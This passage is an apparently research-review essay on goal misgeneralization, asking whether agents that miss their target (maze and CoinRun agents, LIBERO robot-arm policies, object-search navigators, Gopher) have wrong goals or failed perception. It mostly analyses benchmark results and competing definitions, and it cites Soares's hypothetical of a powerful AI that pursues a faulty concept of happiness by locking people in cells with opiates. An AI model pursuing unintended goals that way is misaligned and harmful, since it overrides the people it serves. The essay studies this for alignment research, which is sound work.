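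To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. If each agent's choice shows which grid it uses, agents that prefer green should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They generally did, and the regression had an R² of 0.56, meaning that one preference accounted for just over half of the variation in the other.

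On this account, ordinary training left some of these agents blind to certain objects. They moved skilfully to the gem and passed a red line that their goal detector could not pick up. They may never have compared the two objects, even though an observer would have said that they preferred colour to shape.

The evidence for this is behavioural, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not look for the detectors inside the networks. Nearly half of the variation is also unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, as an agent that uses the green grid should, but chose the red line over the yellow gem. It may have learned to recognize the shape of a line and only secondarily to favour green.

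### Results that the colour account leaves unexplained

Another group of 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background. A red line appears in only one grid, so the researchers expected its colour to be unambiguous to these agents. They then tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem, which both appear at full strength in the red grid. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they don't know why.

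Some of these red-trained agents also seemed to steer away from blue and green lines. The researchers suggest that the agents may have perceived these lines as walls. If so, the agents detected the lines but misidentified them.

Some agents also did surprisingly well when both objects were invisible, reaching one in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement. They must have had an efficient way of searching the maze, though the researchers could not say what it was. An agent like this can look purposeful even on a level where it detects no goal.

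Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another performed worse than random movement when the lines appeared in only one colour grid. The agents differed only in their random seed, so a finding about one trained network may not hold for another trained the same way. This caution also applies to the cheese network, although Mini and colleagues found broadly similar influences of distance in networks trained with other cheese regions.

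### Wanting an object or telling it apart

Brown and Young studied maze agents' preferences between objects on a larger scale, and their agents chose consistently between pairs. They used more than 100 training sequences and later added others with distracting objects. They tested each agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Every square in their mazes is 16 by 16 pixels, so their objects could not vanish as the red line did.

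Their scores come from the Elo system that ranks chess players. An agent's scores V for two objects give the probability that it reaches object A before object B:

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 200 points, for example, means the agent should choose the higher-scoring object about 76 percent of the time. Excluding near-ties, the scores were 89.73 percent accurate on pairs not used to fit them. However, they may reflect how strongly a network detects each object rather than how strongly the agent prefers it.

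The scores give some reason to suspect that the agents' choices depend in large part on how well the network can tell objects apart. Shape generally influenced choices more than colour, the reverse of the original line-and-gem result. Object size may partly explain the reversal, since an object of one to four pixels has almost no visible shape. But the networks and objects also differed, and the lines and gems in the corrected 5 by 5 maze were large enough to recognize.

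Black had the weakest influence of any colour. The maze walls were black too, so the colour did little to distinguish a goal from its surroundings. Agents trained on black objects relied on shape when they met new objects.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training alone. At its centre is a table of how similar different features are, as judged by the network. In a simplified version where the agent starts with no preferences, training on a goal g gives another object x the relative value

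value of x / value of g = s(x, g) / s(g, g)

Here s is the sum of the similarities between two objects' features. With the fitted numbers, a red cross has a similarity of 12.57 to itself, 7.87 to a blue cross and 3.66 to a red diamond. An agent trained on the red cross should therefore value the blue cross about 63 percent as much as its goal, and the red diamond about 29 percent as much. Although the result is labelled a value, it depends only on how much the objects resemble each other.

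The same table shows what Brown and Young call feature confusion, where training on one feature changes how strongly an agent pursues another. For instance, training on solid diamonds made solid circles more attractive, although no agent had trained on a circle. It did not make hollow diamonds more attractive. At this resolution, solid diamonds and solid circles are similar blobs, so the agents may have been bad at telling them apart.

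Other results look more like lasting goals. Agents trained on one object and then on another often kept pursuing features of the first, even though those features no longer earned any reward. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still went to blue objects and diamonds, so it must have detected those features.

Earlier learning could also limit later learning. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross became more attracted to red, but learned much less about crosses than an agent that started with the red cross. Brown and Young compare their model to a theory of animal conditioning that predicts a similar effect, called blocking. An animal that already knows a light signals food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Something similar may have happened in CoinRun, where a network that already predicted reward from the end wall would have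 had little left to learn from the coin.

An agent that has failed to learn about crosses in this way might not detect them, or might detect them without connecting them to reward, and its choices would look the same in both cases. Brown and Young's scores are therefore more informative about the objects an agent pursues than about the ones it passes by. An agent that regularly chooses one object over others must be able to tell it apart from them in some way, but it may pass by a low-scoring object either because it doesn't want it or because it doesn't see it. Most objects were in this uncertain group, scoring on average below the option of reaching no object before the episode ended.

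## Which perceptual failures leave robots and current AI agents moving fluently?

Shrinking an image until a line disappears is only one way to stop an agent from registering its target. Sometimes the information never reaches the network. Sometimes the network has never learned to recognize that kind of object, or recognizes it only in its usual surroundings. It may also mistake another object for the target. A network that registers the object correctly but acts as if it had not is a borderline case, because its perception has mostly succeeded.

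Much of the recent evidence comes from robot arms. Many now run on vision-language-action models, networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output the arm's movements. Developers usually start with a model that already links words to images, then train it on recorded demonstrations. These models learn by imitation rather than from reward, but the same ambiguity arises. If the soup always stands in one spot, every demonstration of reaching for the soup also demonstrates reaching for that spot.

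### Moving, swapping and removing objects

Developers commonly test these policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, objected that its test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes. They built a version that changes the objects, their positions, the instruction or the background while keeping each task possible, and ran 50 episodes per task. Policies that had completed more than 90 percent of the original tasks did far worse when the objects were in new positions. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA and π0 completed none and the newer π0.5 completed 38 percent.

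The robot arms moved fluently even when they made mistakes. In one task, the instruction was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they moved an object, the arm went to where the object had been.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. New layouts, which add objects or move the target, cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.1 to 77.1 percent and UniVLA's from 95.2 to 34.3 percent. Adding objects alone made little difference to half of the policies, but moving the target reduced success much more. When the researchers changed the instruction to request another object in the scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to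 reach for the original object.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran six policies on both sets of tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Policy | Original tasks | Objects relocated (LIBERO-PRO) | Layout changed (LIBERO-Plus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8 | 9.4 | 72.6 |
| SmolVLA | 87.3 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| TurboVLA | 97.7 | 5.8 | 73.2 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 11.2 | 74.3 |
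| π0 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 76.9 |
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 31.7 | 85.8 |

The original scores average four groups of tasks and the relocation scores only three, but that cannot account for gaps of this size.

Newer policies handle some changes better. The one in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) completes 69.7 percent of LIBERO-Plus tasks after the camera moves, compared with 15.8 percent for π0 in 2025. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor from an overlapping team, tests 17 policies under 42 kinds of change. The policies complete 63.8 to 98.5 percent of tasks when nothing changes, 33.9 to 71.2 percent when the change is made before the start, and 35.3 to 81.8 percent when it is made while the arm is moving.

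Success rates alone don't show how an arm moved, so Zhang and colleagues recorded where each gripper first closed. In five tasks, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of the six policies closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object. The sixth, π0.5, closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and on the moved object in 42.

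In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed the scene or the instruction in 381 runs of a robot arm controlled by π0.5, then compared its behaviour with the training demonstrations. In 69 percent of runs, the arm carried out a familiar behaviour, such as the scene's original task or a different task from training. In 27 percent it followed the change at least roughly, and in 4 percent its movement lost all coherence. When the arm didn't follow the change, it still moved coherently about 19 times in 20. People labelled the runs by eye, but a second person who labelled 117 of them largely agreed on which showed familiar behaviours.

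Robots can move fluently even without a request. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) gave six trained policies an empty instruction. All six started moving in every episode, and five often completed a task nobody had specified.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the policies had memorized movements and layouts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes the same failures but adds that they do not by themselves establish memorization. This more cautious reading is better, because an arm that returns to the object's old position could have lost track of the object at any of several stages.

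### Information that never reaches the network

Like the maze agents that never received the red line, robots can lose information before it reaches the network. For example, a camera can be blocked, fail or deliver its images late. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) simulates these problems for six policies that normally combine a fixed camera with one on the robot's wrist.

| What the policy lacks | Tasks completed, range across policies |
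|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.5–98.8% |
| Sight of the target object | 81.0–93.4% |
| Sight of the gripper or the points of contact | 16.2–71.6% |
| One of the two camera views | 10.1–29.3% |
| Up-to-date images from one camera | 16.6–34.5% |

Hiding the target had the smallest effect. These averages include episodes in which the mask covered only part of the object or only part of the movement, so they overstate how well the arms would do if the object were completely hidden throughout. Still, a policy that has learned where an object usually stands depends much less on seeing it, so its success is weak evidence that it registered the object.

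Losing sight of the gripper usually hurt performance far more, because a grasp depends on small corrections that a remembered position can't supply. The benchmark's 200 runs on a real arm showed the same sensitivity to missing views and unfamiliar layouts.

### Features that training never required

The gridworld tree that followed walls had never learned to use the goal square. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about robot demonstrations. In LIBERO, the instruction usually narrows the movements to a small set, so a policy can match the demonstrations without learning how its actions should depend on the scene. They trained two policies on a real robot arm, one with standard demonstrations and the other with an equal number in which the same instruction required different movements in different layouts. With objects in new positions, the first policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials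 and the second in 35.

π0 seems to lack the link between an object's name and its place in the image, which is a more specific failure than a general habit. Attention weights determine how much one part of a network's input draws on another. Zhang and colleagues measured attention from the words naming an object to the part of the image that contained it. In PaliGemma, the model from which the π policies started, this attention followed an object to its new place. In π0 it fell to 0.79 times the image average, while in π0.5 it was 6.38 times the average. The difference existed before either policy trained on LIBERO, so π0 had probably lost the link during its earlier robot training.

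Attention is only a rough guide to what a network represents, but π0 also never closed its gripper on the moved object first in the 200 swap episodes. In another test, it reached 42.5 percent of objects that had moved less than 20 centimetres, so it can detect objects. It seems to detect something it can grasp without identifying it as the requested object.

The same failure can affect a single object. π0.5's attention is well aimed for most named objects, but it barely distinguishes BBQ sauce from the other items on the table. *GuidedVLA* (2026) reports that π0 made "phantom grasps" on real robots, reaching for empty space near the target, and attributes them to the model's reliance on contrast and highlights instead of the features that identify the object.

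Recognition can also depend on familiar surroundings. This may have happened in the CoinRun network, which responded to a yellowish shape beside a wall as if it were a coin. Fei and colleagues found that their robot policies ignored extra objects but failed when the target moved. They similarly conclude that the policies had learned the target's usual position rather than what makes it the target.

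Zhang and colleagues' results by distance seem to support this at first. They moved three objects in one group of LIBERO tasks and left the old places empty. π0.5 reached every object they had moved less than 20 centimetres, 55 percent of those moved 20 to 30 centimetres, and 24 percent of those moved further.

Attention from the object's name stayed high even when the object was far from its usual place, so weaker recognition does not seem to explain the decline in reaching, although it would produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instruction first draws the arm towards the familiar place, and that nearby visual cues, mostly from the wrist camera, then refine the movement. These cues can correct a small displacement but not a large one. It is therefore still hard to find a clear case of a robot that recognizes objects only in familiar surroundings.

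### Another object in its place

A CoinRun network once misidentified its own crouching character as a saw. The robot arm that picked up soup when asked for salad dressing seems to have made a different kind of error. It reached for the same spot even when nothing was there to mistake for the bottle, which suggests that the location mattered more than the object.

Chen and colleagues tested this more closely by swapping two objects and then shifting them. An arm replaying fixed coordinates would have missed the object now near the target's old position, because that object had been shifted. In all nine runs, the arm followed it to its shifted position and ignored the object named in the instruction. The arm was still using vision, but to move towards whatever stood roughly where the target used to be.

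Position strongly affects performance even when the target remains available. In *LIBERO-VPro*, policies performed well with distractors that resembled the target but did much worse when a distractor disrupted the familiar layout, for example by occupying the target's original place.

Similar errors occur when the instruction changes but the scene does not. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, asked four policies for a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, the policies went for the object from the original instruction in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of attempts. Two of the policies also controlled real robots and made the same choice in 80.8 and 94.2 percent of trials. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) also found that policies grasped at objects from the training task after the instruction had changed.

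These robots may have failed to find the requested object in the image, which an observer could interpret as a preference for the familiar one. Jiang and colleagues trained a probe on the part of the network that processes the instruction, and it recovered the requested object's name almost perfectly. This shows that the network had retained the name, but not that it had found the object in the image. In one example, the words "BBQ sauce" drew mainly on the part of the image that contained tomato sauce.

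### Located but overridden

The mouse that turned towards the corner while its network tracked the cheese has a close counterpart in π0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that the instruction could influence the arm's movement by two routes. In the first, information from the instruction passes through the image patches to the action part of the network, so the object's current position can affect the movement. In the second, it goes to the action part directly.

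They blocked each route separately after swapping the objects. To be cautious, they did not count a grasp if the requested object was now in another task's usual target position, which reduced the unaltered policy's successes from 42 to 29.

| Route blocked | First grasps on the moved object, of 200 | Tasks completed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 15 |
| Direct route from instruction to action | 64 | 81 |
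| Route through the image | 0 | Not compared here |

Blocking the image route eliminated the correct grasps, so information about the object's new position was already influencing the arm. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of correct grasps, so that route had been pulling the arm back to the object's old position. In the original scenes, the policy still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route. Both routes led to the same place in training, so success there did not reveal the conflict.

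The researchers then strengthened the image route's influence and subtracted the direct route's, without retraining the network or giving it the objects' positions. Across the ten tasks in one LIBERO group, the share of first grasps that landed on the moved object rose from 22.0 to 52.6 percent. For a carton of milk, it rose from 0 of 50 to 46 of 50, so the network must already have had usable information about the milk's position.

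The method did not help with BBQ sauce, whose name the network had barely linked to its appearance. Blocking either route also failed to make π0 grasp moved objects. The same confident reach for an object's old location can therefore have different causes in two policies, or in one policy asked for two different objects.

Driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path show a weaker version of this separation. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removed objects from the models' input images. The missing objects no longer appeared in the written reasoning, but the planned path did not always match the manoeuvre described there. So a model's account of a scene can change without a matching change in its path, although written reasoning may be a poor record of what determines the path.

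### Searching for objects in houses

A robot arm in LIBERO has a familiar place to return to. In object-search tests, an agent must find a named object, such as a sofa, in a house and stop near it. Many of these agents use separate components to detect objects, draw maps and plan routes, which makes it easier to find the source of a failure.

*What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) examined 1,000 episodes by hand and found 120 failures. The detector caused 68 of them, most often because it mistook a bed for a sofa. *CovNav* (2026) attributes 45.5 to 52.3 percent of failed episodes to perception, depending on the dataset. *GoalVLM* (2026) gives a similar share but infers the cause from the agent's final distance from its target, which is a crude indicator. *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (2025) compares a real robot with a simulation and counts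 up to three causes per failure.

The categories differ between studies, so the grouping in this table is approximate, and some rows leave out other causes.

| Study | Missed or false detections | Poor exploration or reasoning | Poor movement or mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* | 57% | 9% | 22% |
| *CovNav*, HM3D v2 dataset | 49% | 21% | 30% |
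| *GoalVLM* | 44% | 37% | 20% |
| *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans*, real robot | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| The same system in simulation | 43% | 7% | 43% |

Perception is usually the largest source of failure, but in *CSG-Nav* (2026), planning problems account for the largest share of the remaining failures, mainly because the agent struggles in narrow or cluttered spaces or runs out of steps. A better detector raises the share of failures that come from other causes, so these percentages reflect each system's design as much as the difficulty of perception.

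False detections matter most here because they can end a search at the wrong object. In *Decide Before You Move* (2026), the agent succeeded in 70.3 percent of 600 episodes. In 72 episodes, about 40 percent of its failures, it stopped at an object it had mistaken for the target. *A Deployable Embodied Vision-Language Navigation System with Hierarchical Cognition and Context-Aware Exploration* (2026) reports that its system stopped at the wrong object in 19.7 percent of episodes on one dataset and 8.8 percent on another.

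Some failures in this category are false alarms. *ApexNav* (2025) notes that an agent sometimes finds a real but unlabelled example of the target, and the simulator records a failure. An observer who trusted the score would suspect the agent's perception or goal, although the error was in the labels.

### What current models misread

Large multimodal models, which accept both text and images, still make perceptual mistakes that people would rarely make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when a question counted as correct only if they answered every variant of it correctly on every repeat.

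Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. That share is partly a result of how Kelly and colleagues chose their questions, because they built each group around a question that at least one model had already answered wrongly. Another benchmark, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), also attributes 53 percent of 8,573 failed first attempts to perception and only 5 percent to faulty reasoning. A third, *HumanSightBench* (2026), finds consistent weaknesses in visual tasks that are easy for people.

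*Humanity's First Exam* asks single-turn questions and doesn't measure movement, so a model can't move closer or look again. The results make it plausible that agents built on such models will sometimes misidentify objects, but they don't show how often this would happen or how the agents would then move.

### What someone watching the path would notice

Whether a perceptual failure looks purposeful depends largely on whether something else gives the agent a destination. A robot arm in the LIBERO benchmark that fails to register that an object has moved can still go to the old place, so its path looks like a preference for that place. An object-search agent that fails to detect a sofa has no usual place to go, so it keeps searching. According to *CovNav*, missed objects lead to timeouts, while false detections lead to premature stops. For example, an agent that mistakes a bed for a sofa goes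 to the bed and stops.

Someone watching only the path could therefore naturally attribute several kinds of failure to a changed goal. The target may be hidden, or the network may never have learned to identify it, so the network goes somewhere else out of habit. The network may treat a lookalike, or whatever is now in the target's place, as the target. It may also locate the target correctly while a stronger habit moves the arm elsewhere, as in π0.5.

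Failures that disrupt the movement are easier to spot. An agent that misses a hazard runs into it, as the CoinRun agent did after researchers made it partly blind to saws. Losing sight of the gripper should make an arm fumble or miss its grasp, although *LIBERO-VPro* reports success rates, not how the arm moved. *ProgVLA* (2026) breaks down 32 failed trials on a real robot. In 10, another object obstructed the arm, and in 8 the gripper did not open in time. An observer would have noticed something wrong in those 18. In 4 others, the robot picked up a different toy animal from the one named in the instruction, and the movement alone would not have shown whether it had confused the two.

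## Is failing to recognize the goal object a wrong goal or a lost capability?

Suppose researchers established that a CoinRun agent goes for every coin it recognizes, but recognizes coins only when they are beside the end wall. On a level with the coin halfway along, it dodges the saws, runs past the coin and ends up at the far right. Nobody has established this about a real agent, but in this hypothetical case we know why the agent missed the coin. The published definitions still lead to different classifications of the failure.

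### One agent under three definitions

By the definition of Langosco and colleagues, this agent shows goal misgeneralization. They require low reward in the new environment and behaviour that looks goal-directed under the formal test that compares agents with devices. A direct run to the far right meets both conditions. They then infer the agent's goal from its path τ:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × η(R)

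A reward function R becomes more credible the better it predicts the agent's path. Each R depends on the true state of the game, not on what the agent detects. The agent is assumed to be looking for coins, but a reward for reaching the right-hand end of the level predicts its run well and a reward for reaching the coin predicts it badly, so we would wrongly infer that its goal is the end of the level.

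Langosco and colleagues also suggest that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function. The coin-blind agent's failure fits neither description well. The agent knows how the game works and that coins bring reward, but it doesn't recognize the coin in the level it is playing.

Armstrong and colleagues define goal misgeneralization purely by behaviour. An agent shows it if the agent appears to maximize the true reward only in training, but appears to maximize some unintended reward function R′ both in training and in the new environment. The coin-blind agent meets this definition, with an R′ that rewards reaching the right-hand end.

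However, this definition puts no limit on R′. For any policy, there is a reward function that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. An agent that mastered the training levels and then got stuck against a crate would maximize such a function. Armstrong and colleagues say that the agent keeps its capabilities, but their formal condition doesn't require this, so read literally it covers almost any failure that follows successful training.

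Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting; otherwise, they call the failure one of capability. They count a model as capable of a task if people can tune it to do the task well in little time compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning might mean rewriting a prompt or training briefly on a small amount of data. Whether the coin-blind agent has a wrong goal or a lost capability therefore depends on how much retraining it would need to recognize coins elsewhere.

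### How much retraining is quick?

The comparison with training from scratch depends on whether one measures the whole task or only coin recognition. Collecting displaced coins requires running, jumping, dodging and recognizing coins, so an agent that already moves well has a large head start on the whole task, even if it has to learn coin recognition from nothing.

The table below compares two agents. The 100,000 steps come from the repair by Armstrong and colleagues, the 200 million come from their original training, and the 5 million is invented.

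| What the agent lacks | Retraining needed | Share of learning the whole task (200 million steps) | Share of learning to recognize coins (5 million steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link from its coin detector to its actions | 100,000 steps | 0.05% | 2% |
| A coin detector that works away from the wall | 5 million steps | 2.5% | 100% |

The agent that lacks only the link counts as capable on both measures. The agent that lacks the detector counts as capable of collecting coins, since it needs only 2.5 percent of the full training. It doesn't count as capable of recognizing them, since it must learn that from scratch.

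Shah and colleagues require the model to have the capabilities "necessary to achieve the intended goal", which suggests assessing recognition separately. That seems the better reading. If researchers measured only the whole task, nearly every agent that moves skilfully but lacks one visual feature would meet this condition, so it would rule out few failures beyond those that requiring competent movement already rules out.

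### Booking flights and spotting wolves

A toy example in an appendix by Shah and colleagues supports the stricter reading. An assistant learns to book flights for a woman named Alice by studying her past choices. It describes each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. It multiplies each of these by a weight and picks the flight with the highest total. Alice's own weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights, while the assistant happens to learn 1, −5 and 2. Both sets of weights lead to the same choice from this training list:

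| Cost | Stops | Night flight | Total with Alice's weights | Total with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | Yes | **−10** | **9** |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |

In both training examples, Alice chose the only non-stop flight, so her views on cost and night travel remained uncertain. The assistant has learned to favour expensive night flights, and when given a new list, it books the flight Alice would like least.

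To apply their capability condition, Shah and colleagues assume that quick tuning means changing the three weights. The assistant is then capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because it would do so with the weights 1, 0 and 0, but it is not capable of choosing the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because that would require a feature it does not have.

The coin-blind agent seems to have the same limitation. Suppose it has a feature for "coin beside a wall", with a large positive weight. A coin on a mid-level platform gives that feature a value of 0, so changing the weight would not send the agent towards the coin. The agent needs a new feature, which makes this a capability failure. An agent with a feature for coins anywhere, but a weight of 0 on it, would instead have the wrong goal.

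Training a real network adjusts both its features and how it uses them, so the two are hard to separate. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as quick tuning is "a thorny question".

Their next appendix seems to conflict with this. It suggests that several well-known failures of image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, can count as goal misgeneralization.

| Study | Intended goal | Misgeneralized goal |
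|---|---|---|
| Narla and colleagues | Detect tumours in photographs of skin | Detect rulers |
| Zech and colleagues | Detect pneumonia in chest X-rays | Detect which hospital took the X-ray |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Tell wolves from huskies | Detect snow |

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made their classifier fail by using only wolf pictures with snow in them. In each case, Shah and colleagues treat the misused visual feature as the goal. By the same reasoning, the coin-blind agent's goal is to reach coins beside walls, so its failure is goal misgeneralization.

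The two positions are consistent if the classifiers could quickly learn to recognize wolves without snow, or tumours without rulers. That is plausible, but Shah and colleagues report no such retraining. The only capability they list for these classifiers is "image feature detection", which a CoinRun network that detects saws and enemies also has. The examples don't settle whether that is enough to count as capable. If it is, the coin-blind agent is capable too. If the flight-booking standard applies instead, a classifier with no feature for wolves is not capable of detecting them.

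Classifiers are also a poor guide because their only action is to label an image, so recognizing the wrong thing and aiming for the wrong thing are the same error. Langosco and colleagues say that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, but that reinforcement learning allows a formal distinction. However, an agent that can't recognize the coin makes a classifier's mistake while still running and jumping, so the same difficulty can arise in reinforcement learning.

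It can also arise in language models. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown variables, and the model had to ask the user for their values before answering. When they then gave Gopher 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the correct answer.

They attribute this to a goal of asking at least one question. But a model that failed to treat 6 as a known number might ask the same thing. One more worked example, without variables, might correct the behavior, and the model would then meet the capability condition under either description. So even a clear retraining result can leave open whether the model had the wrong goal or misread its input.

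### Three pairs of beliefs and goals

An observer who can't look inside an agent has to infer both its goals and its beliefs from the same movements. Consider an agent that can either turn aside to a coin on a platform or run on to the end. Let c be the value it places on getting a coin, e the value it places on reaching the end, and b its confidence that the coin is at the end rather than on the platform. Running on is worth bc + e and turning aside is worth (1 − b)c, so the agent runs on whenever

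e > (1 − 2b)c

At least three quite different agents satisfy this condition:

| The agent | e | c | b | Value of running on | Value of turning aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the right-hand end and sees well | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants the coin and takes it to be at the end | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants the coin and cannot see it elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

An agent that believes the coin is at the end may see a yellow disc on the platform and treat it as scenery. An agent that cannot see the coin there can rely only on its training, in which coins were always at the end. All three agents follow the same path. The run shows only that the inequality holds, and for an agent that cares only about coins, it holds whenever b is greater than one half.

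One of the main experiments by Shah and colleagues has the same ambiguity. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gains reward for apples, loses reward when a monster hits it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters after the first 25 steps, but this agent kept collecting shields even when the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples.

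Shah and colleagues describe the trained agent's goal as somewhere between preferring shields only when monsters are present and always preferring them. An agent that wanted only apples, but acted as if monsters were still nearby, would collect the same shields. The trained agent could see the whole grid, but that doesn't show that it registered the monsters' absence.

### Why more behaviour may not help

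It might seem that enough observation would eventually separate beliefs from goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot do this without further assumptions. Their subject is how a machine might learn what people want by watching them. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner includes every bias, lapse and false belief. The resulting policy is

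π = p(R)

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof is short, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy. Every reward function is therefore compatible with a person's behavior, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged. The reversed planner −p treats every reward as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Combining −p with −R therefore produces the original policy. In CoinRun, this would be an agent with a negative reward for reaching the right-hand end of the level and a planner that minimizes reward.

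Simplicity alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. By this measure, the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Some of the simplest pairs are useless, such as a planner that just follows the policy combined with a reward that is always zero. For CoinRun, that pair is the purely reactive explanation. A researcher who prefers the wrong-goal explanation because "head right" is simple therefore has to explain why the reactive explanation, which has no goal, isn't better.

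This part of their argument is weaker than the proof because they only conjecture that the sensible division into planner and reward is much more complex than the useless ones. If a network actually locates coins and then plans a route, describing those steps might be the shortest way to generate its behaviour. The argument may also prove too much, since one could similarly "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists every event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide in physics. Neither point rules out the reversed pair.

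Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour or a likely goal, which they call normative assumptions. People must share some of these, since they often agree about what others want. It seems safe to assume that a game-playing agent chooses sensibly given what it detects. That rules out the agent that hates the end of the level, but not the three agents in the table, which all choose sensibly. The theorem also applies only to behaviour, and researchers can get other evidence by examining a trained network's internal activity.

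An observer who only wants to predict more runs on similar levels can ignore the problem. Other questions, for example what the agent would do if it could see the coin, require separating its beliefs from its goals.

### Is "misgeneralization" the right word?

*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (Soares, 2023) argues that the term "misgeneralization" combines different problems. Soares imagines two AI systems that tell jokes and buy flowers during training, apparently to make people happy. One does pursue happiness, but its concept of happiness is faulty, and when it becomes powerful it locks people in cells and fills them with opiates. The other never pursued happiness. It had a mixture of other goals that happened to produce kind behaviour in training, and the balance between those goals later changed.

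Soares thinks the word "misgeneralization" suits the second system especially badly. Primates that invented condoms did not misapply a concept of genetic fitness, because they had never pursued one. Developers would also have to repair the two systems differently, by correcting the first system's faulty concept of happiness and by making the second system care about happiness at all.

The same distinction applies to CoinRun. An agent that looks for coins but counts only those beside walls has a faulty concept of a coin, while an agent that just runs right never pursued coins.

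Soares also worries that people will dismiss the whole group as a "skill issue" that smarter systems will outgrow. A system can understand what people mean by happiness and still pursue something else. Saying that the coin-blind agent "fails to recognize the coin" could mean two things. The agent may pursue whatever it identifies as a coin but detect coins poorly, in which case the dismissal would be correct. Or training may have taught it to pursue coins beside walls, in which case the dismissal would be wrong, because better vision would only make it clearer that the coin on the platform isn't beside a wall.

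Several replies defended the term. Steven Byrnes uses "generalization" neutrally for whatever an agent does in situations it was not trained on, and "mis" to mean that the programmer did not intend it. Another commenter thought the term still implied that one natural, correct generalization exists, and suggested "malgeneralization", while conceding that it might sound like malice. A third argued that the term refers to a behavioural goal, one that an observer attributes to a system to model what it does, and gave the CoinRun agent and the husky classifier as examples. On that usage the coin-blind agent qualifies, because the term applies whatever the cause of the behaviour.

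Someone who helped write the definition by Langosco and colleagues also replied, and called it "flawed in many ways". One flaw is that an agent's goal may concern things in its model of the world, whereas a reward function concerns states of the environment. If goals concern objects as the agent represents them, the coin-blind agent has the intended goal and represents the level poorly, but if they concern states of the game, it has the wrong goal of reaching coins beside walls.

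The behavioural usage is adequate for describing what an agent did, but it is misleading when used to predict what the agent would do with better information.

### Planning agents that pursue impossible targets

A false belief and what looks like a wrong goal can also combine in agents that plan by imagining future situations, called targets, and then trying to reach them. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the targets are impossible in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*. In their test game, an agent crosses a field of lava to collect a sword and a shield, then defeats a monster. The agent can't drop either item, but once it holds both, it may still plan to pass through a situation where it has neither. It may also imagine a scene that can never occur in the game, such as one with no agent.

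Zhao and colleagues added a component that estimates the number of steps D from the current state s to a target g. After a step to a new state s′, it updates its estimate:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

The count is 0 when the agent reaches its target and infinite if the episode ends somewhere else. The agent never reaches an impossible target, so training gradually pushes the estimated count for that target towards infinity, and the agent learns to reject it.

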